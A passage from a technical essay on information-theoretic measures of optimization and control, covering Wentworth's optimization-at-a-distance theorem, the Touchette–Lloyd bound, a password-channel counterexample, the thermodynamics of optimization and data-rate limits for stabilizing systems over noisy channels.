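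Another commenter, kave, said that the reference should be whatever would happen without the optimizer, and that where this distribution comes from was outside the scope of Wentworth's work. Wentworth agreed. For the game, kave suggested the behaviour of an "instinctual" player, perhaps from a statistical model of typical inputs. Even such a crude baseline gives a finite answer. If each input has a one-in-a-million chance of being a stray keypress, a deliberate keypress counts as about 20 bits of optimization. A player who makes 10,000 deliberate keypresses in an hour then applies about 200,000 bits, far less than 36 million.

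The same dispute arose in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of ways to quantify optimization. One participant imagined a robot that tidies a room. If the room would otherwise have been tidy with probability 1/2048, and the robot always succeeds, it has applied 11 bits of optimization. The more confident someone is that the room would have stayed untidy, the more bits they credit to the robot. A critic replied that finding the default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but the measure reflects this only if the default distribution already includes the difference. Another worry was that an observer who knew everything would see no optimization, because nothing the robot did would surprise them.

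The robot's defender answered that the bits compare the actual world with a fixed alternative, so learning that the robot did tidy the room doesn't reduce them to zero. Anyone who finds imagined alternatives too subjective can set up the same messy room with and without the robot and record what happens. This is a good answer for rooms and robots, though small baseline probabilities take many trials to measure. If the room stays untidy in all 100 trials without the robot, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the baseline is below about 3 percent, which supports a claim of 5 bits. Supporting 11 bits would take about 6,000 trials. Nobody can run such an experiment for a party.

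### Large effects from little steering

In a further objection, a commenter imagined sending a few lines of code to a remote server, where they start a superintelligence that optimizes every aspect of the world. The chance of typing those lines at random is small but not astronomically small, so the sender has applied only a modest number of bits. Wentworth accepted this but pointed out that the sender has not chosen the superintelligence's goal, which would take more bits to specify.

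Suppose that random typing would start the superintelligence with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, that nothing else could start it, and that 20 further bits of the code determine which of about a million goals it has. If the sender leaves those 20 bits to chance, the world receives 1,000 bits of optimization, however thoroughly the superintelligence transforms it, and any particular goal has only about a one-in-a-million chance. A sender who also sets the 20 bits applies 1,020 bits and determines the goal.

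The theorem limits how far an optimizer can change the probabilities of distant outcomes, given how improbable its own outputs would have been without it. It does not limit the size of the optimizer's effects, which does not appear in the formula. A hiker who can only kick a loose stone or leave it alone may be able to start an avalanche, but cannot choose which of ten cabins it hits. Someone who arranges ten coins in a chosen pattern of heads and tails applies ten bits relative to tossing them, though the coins barely move.

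### Other optimizers on the path

The superintelligence in this example does nearly all the optimization, but the calculation doesn't count it. One commenter asked whether the theorem assumes that no optimization happens in the intermediate steps. Wentworth replied that it assumes only that the world outside the optimizer works the same way in both cases. The environment may contain other optimizers, but the theorem measures the contribution of the optimizer being studied.

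The commenter ACrackedPot thought that a later optimizer could nevertheless increase an earlier one's contribution, just as removing random clutter from a file could help a later program compress the rest. tgbrooks replied that file size and KL divergence are different. If the reference file contains a random English word, a program that always writes "0" saves only a few bytes, but its divergence is infinite because "0" is not an English word.

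ACrackedPot then described a machine that compresses small numbers more than large ones. In one version, the input is a number from 1 to 128, each equally likely, and the machine divides numbers up to 64 by four and larger numbers by two, rounding up. An optimizer placed before the machine can halve every number first, so that only the numbers from 1 to 64 occur, which is one bit of optimization. The machine then turns them into 16 equally likely results. Without the optimizer, those 16 results would have had a combined probability of one half, with the other half spread over 32 larger results. The optimizer therefore makes each of the 16 twice as likely, so the divergence is still exactly one bit.

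ACrackedPot's intuition is right for entropy. The optimizer lowers the entropy of the machine's input by 1 bit, from 7 to 6, and the entropy of its output by 1.5 bits, from 5.5 to 4. A later process can therefore amplify the narrowing that an earlier one causes. KL divergence does not grow this way because the same machine also processes the reference distribution.

Similarly, the party's caterer turns an order of a few words into dozens of dishes, each far more specific than the order. Most of this precision comes from the kitchen, which would treat the same order the same way no matter who sent it. If the planner's order is only moderately improbable under the reference distribution, the meal can't be more improbable than the order, however unusual the meal would be in a world without caterers.

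Lang asked what happens when an action changes how another agent works. If the planner persuades the caterer never to cancel, the rule that connects orders to food seems to differ between P and Q, which would violate the assumption. The assumption holds again if the caterer's policy is a variable in the graph. The planner's words then change the policy, and a fixed rule determines the food from the policy and the order. Lang's other example was a bacterium that may or may not divide, depending on what someone does, so that even the number of variables seems to change. This problem can be avoided by using variables that describe regions of space instead of individual bacteria. Both solutions require a graph that already includes every way the optimizer could change the world, and building one for a real caterer would be very difficult.

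The theorem also does not divide the credit among several optimizers. Suppose two caterers each bring food to the party, and either delivery would be enough. In the reference distribution, a caterer who isn't optimizing turns up half the time. Replacing just one caterer with a non-optimizing one doesn't change the chance of food, since the other still brings it, so each has individually applied zero bits to the food's arrival. Replacing both lowers the chance to three quarters, so together they have applied log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits.

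## How much steering an observation adds

Suppose the planner can control the lights in the party hall from a phone, but the app has only one button, which switches the lights from on to off or from off to on. The lights are equally likely to start on or off. A planner who can't see the hall can't change these odds, whether they always press the button, never press it or toss a coin to decide. A planner with a camera in the hall can always make it dark by pressing the button only when the lights are on, or always make it bright by pressing only when they are off.

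Let X be 1 if the lights are on at first, A be 1 if the planner presses the button, and Y be 1 if the lights are on afterwards. Then

Y = X ⊕ A,

where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. One bit of observation has turned no control over Y into complete control.

The planner with the camera presses the button half the time, just as a coin would, so the presses contain zero bits of optimization relative to the coin, but the lights contain one bit. The theorem that bits of optimization can only be lost doesn't cover optimizers that observe the world before acting, so it doesn't rule this out.

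In this example, one bit of observation adds one bit of steering. Whether it can ever add more depends on how we measure steering.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

One measure is entropy reduction, H(X) − H(Y), which is how much more predictable the environment becomes. In 2000 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, called feedback control essentially "a zero sum game" and proved that

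H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

I(X;A) is the mutual information between the initial state X and the action A. B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. A blind policy's actions are independent of X, while a sighted policy's actions depend on it.

For the toggle button, B is zero, because two different starting states lead to two different end states whether or not the planner presses it. If the app also had an "all off" button, B would be one bit, and the planner could darken the hall without a camera. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, compares foam earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs make the sound in the ear more predictable whatever the outside noise is. The headphones have to pick up that noise and produce its inverse, so their output shares a lot of information with it.

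The theorem also covers imperfect observation. Suppose the planner has no camera and relies on a caretaker who reports the state of the lights incorrectly one time in ten. The caretaker's report contains 0.53 bits of information about the lights. If the planner acts on it, the hall is dark 90 percent of the time, and the entropy of the lights falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a reduction equal to the information in the report.

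The proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) treats a sighted policy as a collection of blind ones. Consider only the occasions on which the policy takes some action a. On those occasions the initial state has the distribution P(X | a), and the same action follows every time, as it would under a blind policy. The entropy therefore falls by at most B:

H(Y | a) ≥ H(X | a) − B.

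Averaging over the actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B. Knowing the action cannot raise the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A), and hence

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B = I(X;A) + B.

A policy can use information badly and fall short of a reduction of that size. Touchette and Lloyd analysed a controller that reads a noisy sensor and subtracts the reading from the state. Suppose a room's temperature varies around its target with a standard deviation of one degree, and the thermometer's errors have the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed, a reading contains half a bit of information about the temperature. Correcting by the full measured deviation leaves the variance unchanged, because it replaces the room's variation with the thermometer's error. Correcting by half the measured deviation halves the variance and reduces the entropy by half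 a bit, the most the theorem allows.

The theorem covers one observation followed by one action. Repeated feedback is harder, and *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the corresponding bound for several steps as "very weak".

### A five-bit guessing game

The same guide illustrates the theorem with a game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

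Without any information, the best strategy is to enter any string except 00000, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 in two of 32 cases, and its entropy is slightly below 5 bits. A player who can see the first few digits copies them and enters ones for the rest.

| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy of output (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.938 | 0.063 |
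| 1 | 1/16 | 4.851 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.637 | 0.363 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.108 | 0.892 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.829 | 2.171 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The first digit adds less than a tenth of a bit of entropy reduction, and the fifth adds 2.83 bits. One further bit of observation can add more than one bit of entropy reduction because the theorem limits only the total. A player who has used the first four bits inefficiently can therefore make up for it with the fifth.

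In this game B is one bit. If the computer's string is always 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a player who enters 11111 without looking gets 00000 every time. Someone who saw only the four-digit player's outputs could therefore infer that the player had at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information, although the player actually had 4.

A better-chosen test gives a better estimate. If the computer picks only among the 16 strings that end in 1, the four-digit player always matches. The entropy then falls from 4 bits to zero, and the inferred minimum rises to 3 bits.

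The inference doesn't work in reverse. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each one never matches. The player's actions share 5 bits with the computer's string but don't reduce the entropy, so even the blind strategy does better.

B has to allow for any starting distribution, even though the player faces only one, as a harsher version of the game shows. Suppose a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. The computer's string is one of four, each equally likely, so the initial entropy is 2 bits. A player who sees the string gains 2 bits of information and reduces the entropy to zero. A blind player guesses right a quarter of the time, and the entropy rises to 4.53 bits. If B were the best blind result from this same start, −2.53 bits, the theorem would limit the sighted player's reduction to −0.53 bits, when the actual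 reduction is 2 bits. But if the starting string is certain, a blind player can always enter it and keep the entropy at zero. B is therefore zero, and the theorem correctly limits the sighted player's reduction to 2 bits.

### A password and a million bits

In 2023 Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation could unlock. He conjectured that observing N bits could add at most N, but he measured optimization differently from Touchette and Lloyd. He imagined giving the system a random goal G, a long string of fair coin tosses. The system observes O, which is independent of the goal, and chooses an action based on both. The amount of steering is then

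max I(G;Y),

the most that anyone could learn about the goal from the outcome, over all ways of choosing actions. This is a form of channel capacity in which the sender can see some of the channel's noise but the receiver can't.

With the toggle button, a planner who can't see the hall has a capacity of zero, because the final state of the lights reveals nothing about what the planner wanted. A camera raises the capacity to one bit, so the conjecture holds in this case.

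Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on a commenter's attempts. A channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password. Otherwise, the output is zero. The password is random, and the observation O is the password.

A blind sender has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing the password, so the capacity is about a million bits divided by 2⁵⁰, or roughly a billionth of a bit. A sender who knows the password can transmit all million bits. Fifty bits of observation therefore add about a million bits of steering, multiplying it by about 2⁵⁰, or a million billion.

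Observing a single bit is enough to disprove the conjecture. Suppose the message is an n-bit number, and a hidden coin toss determines whether only even or only odd numbers get through. A sender who knows the toss can convey n − 1 bits, while one who doesn't can convey only about n/2. When n is large, knowing the toss nearly doubles the capacity.

Wentworth suspected that doubling was roughly the limit for each observed bit. One argument for this is that a blind sender can guess the N hidden bits and be right one time in 2ᴺ. But the toggle button is an exception. A blind planner who guesses the state of the lights is right half the time, yet has a capacity of zero rather than half a bit, because a wrong guess produces the opposite result.

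A firmer limit comes from counting policies. A system that observes N bits needs an action for each of the 2ᴺ possible observations. With m actions there are m to the power 2ᴺ such policies. The outcome depends on the goal only through the policy, so it can reveal at most

log₂(number of policies) = 2ᴺ log₂ m

bits about the goal. Each further observed bit doubles this ceiling.

### Why the two results are compatible

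The theorem measures entropy reduction, which is how predictable the outcome becomes, no matter which outcome it is. The counterexample uses Wentworth's capacity, which measures the ability to choose among many outcomes. A sender without the password can easily make the password channel's output predictable, since any fixed guess will almost always produce zero. The password is useful only for selecting a particular message.

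The baselines also differ. Wentworth compared sighted and blind senders who face the same random password. Touchette and Lloyd's B covers every starting distribution, including those in which the password is certain and a blind sender can use the right one every time.

Under Wentworth's measure, observation adds nothing to such a generous baseline. Letting the receiver see the password too can only help. Each possible password then gives a channel whose password both sides know, and they can do no better than the best of these channels allows. A blind sender could do equally well on that channel if its password were certain from the start, so the baseline already includes the million bits.

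A commenter on the theorem found that the same thing happens when expected utility replaces entropy. Some pair of starting state and action gives the greatest expected improvement, and a blind policy can achieve that improvement if the world always starts in that state. A sighted policy's result is an average over state-action pairs, so it cannot be higher. The resulting inequality is true but contains no information about what a policy has observed.

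Entropy avoids this problem because it is not an average over individual cases. When the lights always start on, the toggle button has no uncertainty to remove. The uncertainty that the planner removes by looking exists only when the lights could start either on or off.

### Steering toward a goal

For many purposes, neither measure is quite right, because an outcome can be predictable without being the one the party planner wants. In August 2026 a fellow at Dovetail Research, a group that studies the theory of agents, extended the theorem to measures based on KL divergence.

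One extension uses the same proof. Choose any fixed distribution Q and measure how much further from Q the environment is after the action than before it:

D(P(Y)‖Q) − D(P(X)‖Q).

This increase is at most the mutual information I(X;A) plus the largest increase that a blind policy can achieve from any start. If Q is uniform, the inequality is the original theorem. If Q is also the distribution the environment would have without the optimizer, the increase is the number of bits of optimization added.

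The main result is about movement *toward* a distribution G that describes the desired outcomes. G can depend on the starting state and can spread probability over several outcomes. In poker, for instance, the best strategy with a fairly strong hand may be to raise, call and fold with certain probabilities, because opponents could exploit a player who always did the same thing.

The loss of a policy π is the average divergence of the actual outcomes from the goal,

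L(π) = E[D(G ‖ P(Y|X))],

where the average is over the starting states. This loss is infinite if a policy makes a desired outcome impossible in any starting state that can occur. Let L* be the smallest loss that a blind policy can achieve *from the actual starting distribution*. The theorem then has the form

I(X;A) ≥ L* − L(π) − c√L(π).

The proof compares π with a blurred version that takes each action as often as π does overall but ignores the state. Blurring removes the mutual information between state and action. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the outcomes of the two policies is at most that mutual information. But this divergence averages over the actual outcomes, while the loss averages over the outcomes in G. The correction term c√L(π) accounts for this difference and is zero when π meets its goal exactly.

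The number c depends on the probabilities of the starting states. Following the steps of the proof for a blind baseline, with natural logarithms throughout, gives a sufficient value of

c = √(½ E[ln²(1/P(X))]) + 2√2/e,

which is about 1.53 for two equally likely states.

In one example, rain is as likely as not, and someone can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. The goal is to be outside with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it is dry. Always taking the umbrella has an infinite loss because it never succeeds on a dry day. The best blind policy is to always go out and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. This succeeds half the time in both kinds of weather and has a loss of one bit.

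If a policy succeeds 99 percent of the time in either weather, its loss is about 0.01 bits and the correction is about 0.22, so its actions must share at least 0.76 bits with the weather. The original theorem does not show that the person looked outside at all. Staying at home guarantees failure, which makes the outcome perfectly predictable and removes a full bit of entropy. The successful policy removes only 0.92 bits, which is less than B.

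This example also shows that the inequality needs some correction. If the person's mistakes are taking the umbrella on dry days and leaving it on wet ones, the actions contain 0.92 bits of information about the weather, but the inequality without the correction would require 0.99 bits.

In another example, a service can break down in six ways, and an operator has five possible repairs. Every fault has at least one repair that works. An operator who always picks a working repair has zero loss, so the correction disappears and the mutual information must be at least L*.

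To take simple numbers, suppose all six faults are equally likely, four of the repairs fix one fault each, and the fifth repair fixes the other two. The best blind policy chooses the fifth repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Its loss is

(4/6) × log₂ 6 + (2/6) × log₂ 3 ≈ 2.25 bits.

The successful operator's actions therefore contain at least 2.25 bits of information about the fault, and exactly 2.25 bits if the operator never uses a repair that doesn't work.

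The original theorem guarantees only 0.26 bits, because the operator removes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of entropy and a blind policy can remove log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The blind policy does this when the service starts with one of five faults and the policy always applies a repair that fixes only the sixth, so the repair always fails.

The new baseline is also easier to calculate, since it uses only the actual starting distribution. A standard procedure starts with all actions equally likely and repeatedly shifts probability toward the actions that reduce the loss most. After n rounds, the loss is within ln(number of actions)/n of the minimum. With five possible repairs, it is within about 0.02 bits of the minimum after a hundred rounds.

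For the password channel, the new theorem gives a figure closer to the one Wentworth originally expected. Suppose the goal is to send one particular message successfully. The best blind policy sends that message with a random password and succeeds one time in 2⁵⁰, so its loss is 50 bits. A policy that always succeeds needs at least 50 bits of information, which is exactly what the password provides. By this measure, observing those 50 bits adds 50 bits of steering. The million-bit figure comes only from counting how many different messages the sender could have chosen.

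### Are locks special?

One commenter thought the password example was a kind of cheat, because small formulas and gestures don't produce enormous effects in the world as a whole, and we would have magic if they did. Wentworth replied that a few bits of knowledge often allow a great deal of optimization. Someone who knows which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, can produce huge quantities of fertilizer or explosives.

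The commenter answered that this is knowledge of laws, whereas the password is knowledge of a state. The same catalyst works in every factory, but each factory's operators still need to know what is in their own tanks.

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem accounts only for knowledge of the system's state, X. It takes the system's laws as given, so a policy can fit them perfectly and still have no mutual information with X. A planner who always presses "all off" is blind in the theorem's sense, but still has to know which button that is. Similarly, if the password never changed, a blind policy that happened to contain it would open the channel every time.

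Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, measured the knowledge of laws that a policy contains. They considered an environment with n states and m actions, and assumed that an observer initially regards all possible laws as equally likely. They proved that a deterministic policy that is optimal for any reward other than a constant one then conveys exactly

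n log₂ m

bits about the laws. With ten states and four actions, for example, this is 20 bits. The figure makes sense because the observer has no reason to expect one action rather than another in any state. All mⁿ policies are equally likely to be the best one, so learning which one is best provides log₂ mⁿ bits.

A longer reply to Wentworth began as an attempt to disprove the password example and ended up accepting it, with conditions. It models the world as a string of bits and the world's laws as a list of simple reversible operations on those bits. A lock is then a sequence of operations that compares some bits with a password and, if they match, swaps a message into the target. The message can be any length, but the sender also has to know what the operations do, and each one involves several addresses in the string.

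Suppose the string has about four million bits, so an address takes 22 bits. In the most efficient version, each operation involves four addresses and moves one bit of the message. Describing the operations one by one takes 88 bits for each bit of the message, or 88 million bits for a million-bit message. When the operations are described this way, the sender's knowledge always exceeds the optimization it makes possible.

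But the operations are so regular that a short rule can describe them all. The rule specifies only four starting addresses and the number of repetitions, which takes 88 + 20 = 108 bits. Real physical laws are similarly regular because they are the same everywhere, so a little knowledge of them can be very useful.

The reply also covers the case where the sender doesn't know some of the laws. Each unknown operation has some chance of scrambling a bit the sender relies on, so the number of reliable bits falls exponentially with time.

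Another objection was that it took a lot of optimization to build the lock, a device that reduces the possible futures to a few. As with the caterer's kitchen, this affects who deserves the credit but doesn't reduce the planner's ability to choose.

Locks in this broad sense seem common in human environments. A caterer's seven-digit phone number contains about 23 bits. A planner who knows the number can choose any menu on offer, but one who dials at random will almost certainly not reach the caterer. Email addresses, account names and street addresses work the same way. Locks are less common in undesigned systems, although a hormone that acts only on cells with the right receptor is one example. The conjecture may hold for some broad class of undesigned systems, but nobody in the discussion found a definition of that class.

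### Where the entropy goes

The laws of physics are reversible at the microscopic level, so different states of the whole world never merge into one. An optimizer can make part of the world more predictable only if the uncertainty moves elsewhere or was never independent of the optimizer. Daniel C, writing about the thermodynamics of optimization, distinguishes three ways this can happen.

The optimizer can release the entropy into its surroundings as heat. An "all off" button does this when it reduces two possible states of the lights to one, so the lost bit has to end up in the wiring or the air. Touchette and Lloyd proved that when a blind controller removes entropy from a system, the combined entropy of the controller and environment must rise by at least as much.

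The optimizer can also move the entropy into its own memory. If the planner presses the toggle button only when the lights are on, the lights always end up off, but the phone's record of whether the planner pressed the button still shows whether they were on at the start. James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary demon, which sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door, has to keep a similar record of where each molecule came from.

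Finally, the optimizer can use information it already has. Suppose the camera has stored the state of the lights before the planner acts. The stored image and the lights then contain the same random bit, so their joint entropy is one bit. After the planner turns the lights off, the image still contains one bit and the lights contain none. The joint entropy is still one bit, so this step doesn't have to increase entropy elsewhere.

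A finite memory eventually fills up, and erasing it releases at least k_B T ln 2 joules of heat per bit, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Touchette and Lloyd applied the same conversion from bits to heat to Maxwell's demon. Each bit the demon observes lets it extract at most this much additional heat from the gas and turn it into work.

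These energy requirements are negligible for the planner. Erasing a million random bits has to release only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, while pressing a key takes roughly a thousandth of a joule, hundreds of billions of times as much. The second law therefore doesn't prevent a short password from controlling a long message.

Wentworth considered whether some form of his conjecture might still hold if it counted the entire world, including the agent. A lock could then give an agent great power over one part of the world but not over the world as a whole. He didn't see how to make such a bound informative. If the agent's policy is part of the world, the mutual information between the policy and the world is just the entropy of the policy, whatever the agent has observed.

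## What it takes to hold a distant system on target

When Wentworth proposed optimization at a distance in 2022, he left for later both robustness to changes in the environment and the loop in which an agent acts, observes the result and acts again. Control theory deals with both for the case where everything the controller learns has to pass through a limited channel.

Imagine someone balancing a pole on a cart in another city. A camera beside the cart measures how far the pole leans, a network link carries the measurement to the controller, and the controller sends back a push. In the simplest model, a single number x(t) gives the deviation from the target at step t, and

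x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The factor a is how fast the deviation grows on its own, u is the controller's correction, and w is a disturbance, such as a draught, that is unpredictable but always lies between −d/2 and d/2. If a is 2, an uncorrected lean of one degree becomes two degrees, then four, then eight. An encoder beside the pole measures x exactly and sends R bits per step.

The data-rate theorem states that a controller can keep x within fixed limits forever if the channel carries more than log₂|a| bits per step, and cannot if it carries fewer. With disturbances of this kind, exactly log₂|a| bits per step is also too few.

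### The interval of possible states

The proof tracks how much the controller doesn't know. Suppose it knows that x lies somewhere in an interval of width D. The encoder divides the interval into 2ᴿ equal pieces and reports which one contains x, which leaves an uncertainty of D/2ᴿ. The system's own motion stretches that piece by a factor of |a|. The correction can move the piece back to the target but can't make it any narrower, because it shifts every possible state by the same amount. The disturbance then adds d, so the new width is

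D′ = |a|D/2ᴿ + d.

If 2ᴿ is larger than |a|, the width settles at the value that Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give for this scheme:

D = d/(1 − |a|2⁻ᴿ).

The table shows the case a = 2, starting from a known state. The first column is the number of messages the encoder can choose from at each step.

| Messages | Bits per step | Width after 10 steps | Long-run width |
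|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,023d | no limit |
| 2 | 1 | 10d | no limit |
| 3 | 1.58 | 2.9d | 3d |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0d | 2d |
| 22 | 4.46 | 1.1d | 1.1d |

With one bit per step, each message halves the interval and the motion doubles it again, so the effects of the disturbances accumulate. Two bits hold the width near 2d. No number of bits can bring it below d, because the controller has to act before the latest disturbance happens. Dividing the interval unequally doesn't help, because at least one piece is then wider than average and the state may be in it.

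A very simple controller can meet the condition. In Sahai and Mitter's example, a is 3/2, the disturbances lie between −½ and ½, and the channel carries one bit without error. The encoder reports only whether x is positive, and the controller pushes by 3/2 in the opposite direction. If x is between 0 and 2, multiplying it by a and adding the disturbance gives a value between −½ and 3½, and the push brings it back to between −2 and 2. The same holds when x is negative, so x stays in that range if it starts there.

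The theorem requires disturbances that can take any value in their range. If a is 4 but w is always 1 or −1, one bit per step is enough, even though log₂ 4 = 2. The bit identifies which disturbance occurred, and the controller can compute the new state from that and the previous state.

This is the robustness that Flint's definition requires, and the theorem gives the minimum information needed to achieve it. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem supports the same conclusion, since no blind policy can stop the uncertainty from growing by log₂|a| bits per step. Without corrections, the state of the doubling system after ten steps could be anywhere in an interval of width 1,023d, but with two bits per step the controller keeps it within an interval of width 2d. If we treat both distributions as uniform, the controller has applied about 9 bits of optimization by then, and it applies roughly one more with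 each further step.

### Several unstable modes

A linear system with several variables has modes, which are patterns of deviation that each grow or shrink by a factor of their own. These factors are the eigenvalues λᵢ of the system. The general condition is

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|,

where the sum covers only the modes with |λᵢ| ≥ 1. Suppose a system has three modes with factors 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The two unstable modes multiply the area of the region of possible states by 3 at every step, so the channel must carry more than log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The third mode shrinks by itself and adds nothing to the requirement.

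*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the general versions of the theorem. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) extended it to systems with random disturbances. *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2003) also credits Nair and Evans with the formula.

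The minimum rate therefore depends on how unstable the system is, not on how many parts it has. A stable system may need no information. If a is ½, disturbances of width d never spread the state over more than 2d, even if the controller receives no information. A planner can set the heating in a party hall weeks ahead and expect roughly the right temperature, because a hall that is slightly too warm loses more heat. It is much harder to plan weeks ahead how to balance a pole for one minute.

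### Where distance comes in

The formula does not include distance, but distance usually brings delay. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, found that their results extend to constant delays, so such delays do not raise the minimum rate. Delay does widen the region, because the uncertainty keeps growing until the correction arrives. In the recursion above, with a = 2 and two bits per step, the width is 2d if the controller acts on current reports, 5d if the reports are one step old, 11d if they are two steps old and 3,071d if they are ten steps old. Unlimited bits would reduce that last figure only to 2,047d, so for a rapidly growing deviation, delay soon affects the width far more than the data rate does.

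A long route may also carry less information. Suppose the deviation grows by 20 percent per step, so that controlling it requires at least log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.26 bits per step. Suppose also that each step's report is a single yes-or-no entry, with a 10 percent chance of error each time it is copied. After two copies the capacity is 0.32 bits, which may be enough. After three it is 0.20 bits, so no controller at the end of that chain can hold the system. Relays that correct errors can preserve more of the capacity, but they add delay because they have to collect a block of entries before passing it on.

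The commands also have to get back to the system. A controller that can choose between only two pushes per step is no better off than one that can receive only two different reports, so the direction that carries less information sets the limit. *Control Over Noisy Forward and Reverse Channels* (Yüksel and Başar, 2011) covers the case where both directions are noisy.

### Disturbances of any size

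A normally distributed disturbance has no upper limit, so it will eventually push the state far outside the interval that the encoder has divided. Kostina and colleagues explain that a fixed division of the interval then fails at any data rate, because the encoder cannot indicate where the state is.

Their own scheme adjusts the interval as it runs. When a is between 1 and 2, it needs only one bit per step. This bit usually gives the sign of x, as in the example with a = 3/2, but at scheduled times it indicates whether x is still within the assumed limits. If x is outside them, the controller stops pushing and the limits grow exponentially until they contain x again, after which normal operation resumes. Such disturbances eventually push x past any fixed limits, but the scheme keeps large deviations rare enough that the average deviation stays finite.

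In general, Kostina and colleagues proved that the encoder needs exactly ⌊a⌋ + 1 different messages per step, where ⌊a⌋ is the value of a rounded down to a whole number. For a = 2 this is three, the same number as in the table. Tolerating shocks of any size therefore requires no more messages than tolerating small ones, but the controller must be able to push as hard as necessary.

### Why ordinary capacity is not enough

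Channel noise makes the problem harder in a way that ordinary capacity doesn't measure. Sahai and Mitter showed this, again with a = 3/2, using a channel that delivers any real number intact half the time and loses it the other half. Its capacity is infinite, since the digits of one real number can contain any amount of information.

The best strategy is to send x itself and cancel the deviation whenever the number arrives. Between arrivals, the deviation grows by half at every step. A run of k losses has probability 2⁻ᵏ and multiplies the square of the deviation by (9/4)ᵏ. Such runs therefore contribute to the average square in proportion to (9/8)ᵏ, which grows without limit. Twenty losses in a row happen about once in a million attempts, but they make the deviation 3,300 times as large and its square 11 million times as large.

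The average deviation stays finite because 3/2 × 1/2 is less than one. The same channel is therefore good enough to keep the average deviation small, but not the average squared deviation.

The difficulty comes from acting on the messages. Suppose a controller with a better channel has already stabilized the pole, and a spectator receives the measurements through the channel that loses half of them. If the spectator guesses zero whenever a measurement is missing, the average squared error is only half the average squared deviation. Unlike the spectator's mistakes, a controller's mistakes affect the pole, and they grow with every step until a later message allows the controller to correct them.

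The relevant measure is anytime capacity. Suppose R new bits enter the channel's encoder at each step, and the receiver keeps revising its estimates of all the earlier bits. The α-anytime capacity is the highest rate R for which, at every moment and for every delay k,

P(some bit at least k steps old is still wrong) ≤ c·2⁻ᵅᵏ,

where c is a constant. Ordinary capacity only requires errors to be rare after some long delay chosen in advance. Here the receiver must be able to answer at any time, and its answers about the past must keep improving at the rate α.

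The link to control is that a correction based on a wrong bit from k steps ago has by now produced a deviation proportional to |a|ᵏ. If the average of |x|^η is to stay finite, the probability of such an error has to shrink by a factor of |a|^η per step. Sahai and Mitter proved that stabilizing the system in this sense requires

C_any(η log₂|a|) ≥ log₂|a|.

They also proved a nearly matching converse for cases where the encoder can see what the controller has received.

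For the channel that loses half its inputs, the probability that nothing arrives for k steps is 2⁻ᵏ, so α cannot exceed 1. Keeping the average squared deviation finite when a = 3/2 requires α = 2 log₂ 1.5 ≈ 1.17, which is above that limit, so the anytime capacity at that reliability is zero even though the ordinary capacity is infinite. Keeping the average deviation finite requires only α ≈ 0.58, where the anytime capacity is also infinite. For channels with Gaussian noise and a limit on average power, anytime capacity equals ordinary capacity at every α, so ordinary capacity is sufficient.

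The proof of the requirement turns a controller into a communication system. A sender simulates the unstable system and encodes a message as a series of small disturbances. The controller has to cancel these disturbances to keep the state near zero, so its corrections contain the message. Someone who sees only the corrections can feed them into a copy of the system and recover the bits. The oldest bits are the clearest because the system has amplified them the most. A controller that can withstand arbitrary disturbances must therefore continually receive information about them.

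If the system has several unstable modes, a single number no longer describes the channel it needs. Part II of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* divides the information into parallel streams, each with its own rate and reliability.

Controllers of limited strength face a stricter condition. Suppose a is 2 and the strongest possible push is 10. Once the deviation reaches 11, it grows to 12, then 14, then 18, even if the controller pushes as hard as it can. A single long run of channel errors can therefore put the system beyond recovery. Sahai and Mitter showed that such a controller needs a channel that can carry log₂|a| bits per step without any errors. The channel that loses half its inputs cannot carry bits without error at any rate above zero, and neither can the calendar with its copying errors. Real controllers all have limited strength, so over such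 channels they can at best hold an unstable system for a long time.

### Sensors that nobody designed

The positive results above assume an encoder at the far end that sees the state, knows how the system behaves and uses a code designed for the purpose. The caterer who phones to report a cancellation does something similar for the party planner. But most of the layers between a planner and a distant event were not designed to keep the planner informed.

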